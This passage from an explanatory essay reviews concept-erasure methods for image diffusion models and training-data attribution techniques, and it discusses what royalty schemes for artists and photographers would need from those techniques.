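*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results. Of the eight methods compared, concept ablation was the worst at removing Van Gogh and Picasso and among the least damaging to ordinary scenes. It also barely removed common objects. After the researchers used it on airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, one at a time, a classifier still recognized the object in 97.7% of pictures, compared with 98.1% before. Zhu's group had designed the method for particular characters with an obvious broader category, such as Grumpy Cat, which can be replaced with "cat", and there is no equally natural replacement for "cat" itself. The results for painters are still discouraging, because many living artists worry about models copying their style.

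Both papers also removed 10, 50 and 100 celebrities at once. They used a face-recognition program to count how often the removed celebrities were still identifiable in the model's images, and how often 100 other celebrities the model was supposed to keep were identifiable.

| Test of concept ablation | Celebrities removed | Removed ones still recognized | Others still recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
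| Li and colleagues | 10 | 61% | 78% |
| Li and colleagues | 50 | 64% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | 43% | 59% |
| Sun and colleagues | 10 | 26% | 87% |
| Sun and colleagues | 50 | 2% | 32% |
| Sun and colleagues | 100 | 1% | 11% |

Before any removal, the program recognized the other celebrities 90% of the time in the first test and 98% in the second. The method failed differently in the two tests. In the first, the model could still generate many of the targets, and its images of ordinary scenes became much worse. In the second, it could no longer generate the targets or most of the other celebrities, but ordinary scenes held up fairly well. A difference this large suggests that the training settings mattered a good deal, and both teams were using concept ablation as a rival for their own method to beat, so they had little reason to tune it. In both tests, though, concept ablation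 handled 100 removals badly, and a popular image generator could easily receive more than 100 requests.

It is also slow at this scale, taking two and a half hours to remove 100 celebrities in the first test and an hour and a half in the second. The two papers' own methods calculate the new weights directly instead of training, and each took about five seconds. Sun and colleagues report that theirs left the removed celebrities recognizable 3% of the time and the others 94%.

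Side effects are a problem across the whole field. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that measures, among other things, damage to neighbouring concepts, and described it in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They concluded that removal methods still let some erased content through and are less precise than they look.

### More robust methods and newer models

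Kumari and colleagues claimed little more than these tests found. In their abstract they write of "preventing the generation of a target concept", but in their discussion they say that a distant prompt may still bring the concept back and that a determined user may find one. They describe the work as "a small step" towards an opt-out. The poor results on styles are harder to excuse, because they reported success there.

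Later methods also train the model on prompts written to defeat the removal, so that it learns to resist them. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a model edited with one of these methods, Receler, still produced the removed concept about 15% of the time, for both ordinary and hostile prompts. An unedited model produced it about 95% of the time.

This robustness usually comes with larger changes to the model's ordinary pictures. Sun and colleagues compared methods for removing nudity by how far ordinary pictures drifted from those of the original model. AdvUnlearn, which almost never produced nudity even under attack, had a distance of 57, while the method that changed pictures least had a distance of 38 but protected less well. This trade-off may be easing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, report that attacks on their method succeeded between 4% and 12% of the time, depending on the attack.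 Its pictures were nearly as close to real ones as the original model's, with a distance of 17.4 against 16.7. SalUn, the most robust earlier method they tested, had a distance of 33.6. Their comparison for nudity does not include concept ablation.

Most of this evidence comes from versions of Stable Diffusion that are several years old, but some methods also work on newer models. *GrOCE* (2025) reports a similar balance between removal and preservation on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the larger SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, though only for four cartoon characters. Li, Wang and colleagues also showed examples of their method working on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so Sun and colleagues had to edit some of its embedding layers instead. The loss that Zhu's group devised could in principle train any weights, but a developer using it on FLUX would have to work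 out again which ones to change.

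## Tracing a generated image to its training images and paying their makers

Concept ablation is for creators who want their work removed from a model. Paying creators who leave their work in requires identifying which training images contributed to a given generated image. Searching for similar images is not enough, because a training photograph can closely resemble a generated bus even if the model learned what buses look like from thousands of other photographs.

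Sheng-Yu Wang of Carnegie Mellon led three papers on this problem, all co-authored by Zhu. The researchers settled on a counterfactual definition of influence, in which a set of training images influenced a generated image of a bus if a model trained from scratch without them could no longer generate it. They can test this because two diffusion models trained separately on the same data turn the same random noise into nearly the same image. They remove the suspected images, retrain the model, start from the same noise and check whether the new model still generates the bus.

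Retraining can test a guess about which training images mattered, but it's not a practical way to find them. With $N$ training images there are $2^N$ possible sets to remove, and each requires training a new model. Even removing one image at a time is impractical. Wang's group needed about 16 hours to train a fairly small model on 118,287 photographs, so retraining once per photograph would take more than 200 years on one processor. Stable Diffusion's training set is thousands of times larger.

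### Creating influence on purpose

In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by creating cases in which they already knew what had influenced the generated images. They used Custom Diffusion to teach Stable Diffusion one additional picture, the exemplar, and then generated images of the new object. The exemplar must have influenced those images, because nothing else had changed. They trained 6,930 models, each on one photograph of an object, and 11,362 models, each on a small set of pictures in one style, and generated over 4 million images with them.

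Given one of these images, a good attribution method should find the exemplar among a million other training pictures. The researchers tried networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and ranked the training pictures by how similar their features were to those of the generated image. Off-the-shelf networks put between 19% and 55% of the object exemplars in the top ten, but only 17% to 23% of the style exemplars. Networks built to detect copies or describe style did worse than general-purpose ones. Training an extra layer on the new dataset improved results for both objects and styles.

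The researchers also converted similarity into percentages:

$$\hat P(x\mid\tilde x)=\frac{\max\big(0,\;e^{(s-s_0)/\tau}-\lambda\big)}{\sum_j\max\big(0,\;e^{(s_j-s_0)/\tau}-\lambda\big)}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between the training picture $x$ and the generated image $\tilde x$, and $s_0$ is the highest similarity of any training picture. The number $\tau$ sets how fast the score falls as similarity drops, and $\lambda$ cuts the scores of weak matches to zero. The researchers fitted both to the known exemplars. In one example, this raised the top picture's score from 0.0002% to 34%.

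These percentages estimate how likely a picture is to have been the exemplar, so they are not royalty shares. An ordinary generated image has no exemplar. In three examples with such images from Stable Diffusion, the top training picture scored between 0.2% and 1.2%.

The benchmark is also of little use for predicting how well features work on larger training sets. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated photographs and checked whether the features that did well on the benchmark were also good at finding those photographs. The correlation was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.79 for the first three sizes, but only 0.10 for 1,000 photographs. Zhu adds in his MIT lecture that the benchmark doesn't account for the original training set, which also influenced every image.

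### Unlearning the generated image

Statistics offers an older shortcut, the influence function, which estimates what would happen if a training image were missing. For a generated image $\hat z$ and a training image $z$, each with its caption, the score is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ lists how a small change in each weight would change the loss on an image. The Hessian $H$ describes how the loss on the whole training set curves around the trained weights, and its inverse discounts changes that would raise the loss on many other images. The score is high when the two images depend on the same weights in the same way.

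Each training image has its own gradient, which contains one number for every weight in the model. A method called TRAK compresses the gradients at random to save space, which reduces accuracy. Its successor, D-TRAK, also replaces the usual loss with the squared size of the network's noise prediction. This works better, though D-TRAK's inventors don't know why.

In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) had the model unlearn the generated image, then checked which training images it had become worse at. In principle, they could have unlearned each training image in turn and checked whether the model had become worse at the generated one, but that would have required 118,287 rounds of unlearning instead of one.

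The model never trained on the generated image, so the researchers treat it as if it had. They raise the loss on it and add a penalty for disturbing everything else:

$$-\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)+\frac{N}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}F(\theta-\theta_0)$$

$\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones and $F$ for the Fisher information matrix, of which they keep only the diagonal, one number per weight. Each step of unlearning is then

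$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\hat z,\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size. Dividing by $F$ means that weights the rest of the training set depends on hardly move. The score of a training image is the increase in its loss:

$$\tau(\hat z,z)=\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_{-\hat z})-\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_0)$$

with $\theta_{-\hat z}$ for the weights after unlearning. For a very small step, this is approximately the influence function with $F$ in place of $H$, and that formula gives the same number whichever of the two images is unlearned. This is why the reversal is reasonable. In practice the researchers take larger steps and measure the loss directly, which avoids one of the influence function's approximations.

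As in Custom Diffusion, they changed only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which worked better than changing all the weights. The Fisher matrix mattered much more than this choice, because without it the method did no better than choosing images at random.

To test the method, the researchers generated 110 images with a model trained on MSCOCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs. For each one, they removed the 500 training images with the highest scores, about 0.4% of the total, and retrained the model from scratch. They repeated this leave-K-out test (here K is 500) for rival methods and for larger values of K. The MSCOCO experiments took about 77,000 hours of processor time.

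With 500 images removed, the loss on the generated image rose by 5.6 thousandths, compared with 3.5 for random removal and 5.4 for D-TRAK. The researchers would have had to remove about 57,500 photographs at random, nearly half the dataset, to raise the loss as much. But the lead over D-TRAK is within the margin of error, and removing the images D-TRAK chose changed the pixels of the regenerated picture more. The effect was also fairly specific. In one example, a retrained model no longer drew the original bus but still drew other buses.

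### A search that takes milliseconds

The unlearning is quick, but the program must then measure the loss on every training image, which takes over two hours per generated image. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues trained a much faster method to imitate the slow one.

They first improved the slow method with a better approximation of the Fisher matrix. They then generated 5,000 images, picked 10,000 similar training images for each, and ranked them with the slow method. Next, they trained a small network to predict those ranks from existing features of each image and its caption. The network gives each image a list of numbers, and the more closely a training image's list matches a generated image's list, the higher its predicted influence. The training images' lists can be computed in advance, so tracing a new image is just a search.

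The results for the leave-K-out test with 500 images removed were:

| Method | Time per image | Storage | Loss increase (thousandths) | Pixel difference (hundredths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | – | – | 3.51 | 4.09 |
| Existing features, no extra training | 18.6 ms | 578 MB | 4.88 | 4.63 |
| Fast method (2025) | 18.7 ms | 354 MB | 5.28 | 4.78 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 30 GB | 5.44 | 5.86 |
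| Unlearning (2024) | 2.28 h | 438 MB | 5.57 | 5.07 |
| Improved unlearning (2025) | 2.28 h | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Generating one image took 21.5 seconds, so the fast method adds almost no time. It also keeps about three quarters of the slow method's advantage over random removal (1.77 of 2.32 thousandths). But the existing features had 59% of that advantage before any training, and the fast method keeps less than half of it when measured by pixel difference.

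D-TRAK beat the fast method on both measures and took only about twice as long as generating the image. But it needs much more storage. At the same rate per image, 400 million images would require about 100 terabytes, compared with just over one for the fast method.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version for Stable Diffusion and LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web. For this version, they checked only whether the fast method agreed with the slow one, because retraining Stable Diffusion repeatedly would have cost too much. They acknowledge they can't confirm that either method finds the truly influential images at this scale, and they cite evidence that influence-based methods may weaken on very large models.

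One of their examples gives some reason to doubt the methods. For a prompt about a "lunar sage" with magical owls, both picked out training pictures of owls, though the generated image contained none. The owl pictures may have affected how the model handled the prompt, or the methods may simply be matching words. Nobody can tell which without retraining the model, and a payment scheme based on these rankings would pay the owl photographers either way.

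Newer work has not closed this gap. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) present a fast method that uses the generator's internal activations. They tested it by retraining on three small datasets and scoring how reliably removing the images it chose did more damage than removing random ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On a dataset of paintings, their method scored 0.85, compared with 0.57 for ordinary image similarity. On MSCOCO, the scores were 0.75 and 0.73.

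### What a royalty would require

Wang and colleagues present all three papers as steps towards rewarding the people who supply training data. The appeal is that people would be paid according to how much their work influences the generated images. An illustrator whose work shapes thousands of images a day would earn more than someone whose holiday snapshot influenced none of them.

Cost is no longer the main obstacle. If a processor rents for a dollar an hour, the slow method costs $2.28 per image, far more than the 5 to 10 cents that platforms typically charge. The fast method would cost well under a cent, because it takes a few seconds on a collection the size of Stable Diffusion's.

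But the fast method can't be used to work out how much to pay. It learns only the order of the training images, so it can't distinguish one picture accounting for most of the influence from a million pictures sharing it almost equally. Wang and colleagues tried predicting the scores instead of the order, but accuracy on their ranking measure fell from 0.724 to 0.009. A platform could use the slow method on just the 10,000 most likely candidates, but that takes about a quarter of an hour, or 25 cents at the same rental price. The result would still be an increase in loss, and someone would have to decide how to convert it into money.

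Scoring images one at a time also goes wrong when they matter jointly. Suppose two photographers took nearly identical pictures of the same rare bus, and the model needs only one of them to draw it. Removing either picture changes nothing, so each photographer gets no credit, although removing both would make the bus disappear. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, note that adding up individual scores often underestimates a group's influence. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain:

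$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is now the set of all $n$ contributors, and $v(S)$ is how good the model would be with only the contributors in $S$. The formula averages what contributor $i$ adds to every possible group of the others. Each bus photographer adds the full value to an empty group and nothing to a group that contains the other photographer, so each gets half.

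Calculating this exactly would again require training a separate model for every group. Lu and colleagues avoid retraining by generating images from the existing model, using only the prompts that belong to the contributors in the group. This assumes that one artist's prompts would produce much the same pictures if the other artists had never been in the training set. The method therefore misses most of what an artist contributes to images whose prompts don't mention her, which is a large part of what artists object to. It also values contributors by their effect on the model's overall output, so it could be used to divide a yearly fund but not the price of one image.

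A single score for the whole image can also miss the source of one element in it. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces one element at a time. In an example from its 2025 preprint, TRAK traced a pencil drawing of Pikachu mostly to other pencil drawings, of moths and vehicles, so the owner of Pikachu would get nothing.

Concept-TRAK keeps the form of the influence function but changes the gradients. Instead of the loss on the generated image, it uses the direction that strengthens a chosen concept, which it finds by comparing the model's predictions for two prompts, such as "old woman" and "young woman". In a test with 48 images based on Wang's 2023 benchmark, it put 95.5% of the exemplars in the top ten, compared with 4% for TRAK. For *The Simpsons*, it sometimes mistakenly returned other cartoons. A platform would also have to decide how to split the money between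 Pikachu and the pencil style, because measuring influence can't settle that.

### How creators are paid now

Current payments are much cruder than anything in these papers. Zhang writes, "Mostly, no one is paid", in *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, a 2026 position paper that argues for paying by measured influence. In 2023 Adobe began paying a bonus to stock contributors whose pictures trained Firefly, based on how many pictures they had supplied and how often customers had licensed them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. Neither sum depended on how much a particular work affected a model's output.

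Music companies are further along. According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track the influence of individual songs, while LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide pay contributors according to their share of the dataset. *Computational Copyright*, a 2023 paper on AI music, proposes royalties based on estimates of what retraining would show, modelled on YouTube's system for identifying copyrighted material. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution for music only has to be fit for purpose, and points out that collective licensing already relies on imperfect allocations.

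That is a fair answer to complaints about precision, but *ARTificial* (2025), a legal article against using copyright to deal with generative AI, raises a more basic objection. It argues that it is hard to imagine tracing the weight of one work in a model trained on 5.85 billion captioned images, and that this would be like attributing each output to 5.85 billion copyright interests. The leave-K-out tests partly answer this, at least for small models, since removing a selected 0.4% of the training images did far more damage than removing a random 0.4%.

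The objection is stronger for payments. Suppose a platform charges ten cents per image, sets aside one cent for creators, and divides it using the percentages from the 2023 paper. A training picture with a 1.2% share, the highest of the three Stable Diffusion examples, would earn its maker about a hundredth of a cent. At that share, earning a dollar would take more than 8,000 generated images. A few much-imitated artists might earn a substantial amount, but most contributors would get almost nothing, and a flat payment might suit them better.

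Even with attribution, the money might not reach artists. Verso Books' *Labor not property* argues that fighting over copyright mainly helps labels and licensing companies. Identifying a picture also doesn't change who owns the rights to it. Liu and colleagues warn that their scores do not establish that anyone is entitled to compensation.

Geddes (2026) would give creators credit instead of broader economic rights. Congress could require AI companies to disclose copyrighted training data in the metadata of each output, so that people who like a style can find the artists behind it. No file could usefully list hundreds of millions of pictures, so a company would have to choose which ones to name. A ranking like the one the fast method produces would be enough to make that choice, provided it is also accurate for large models.
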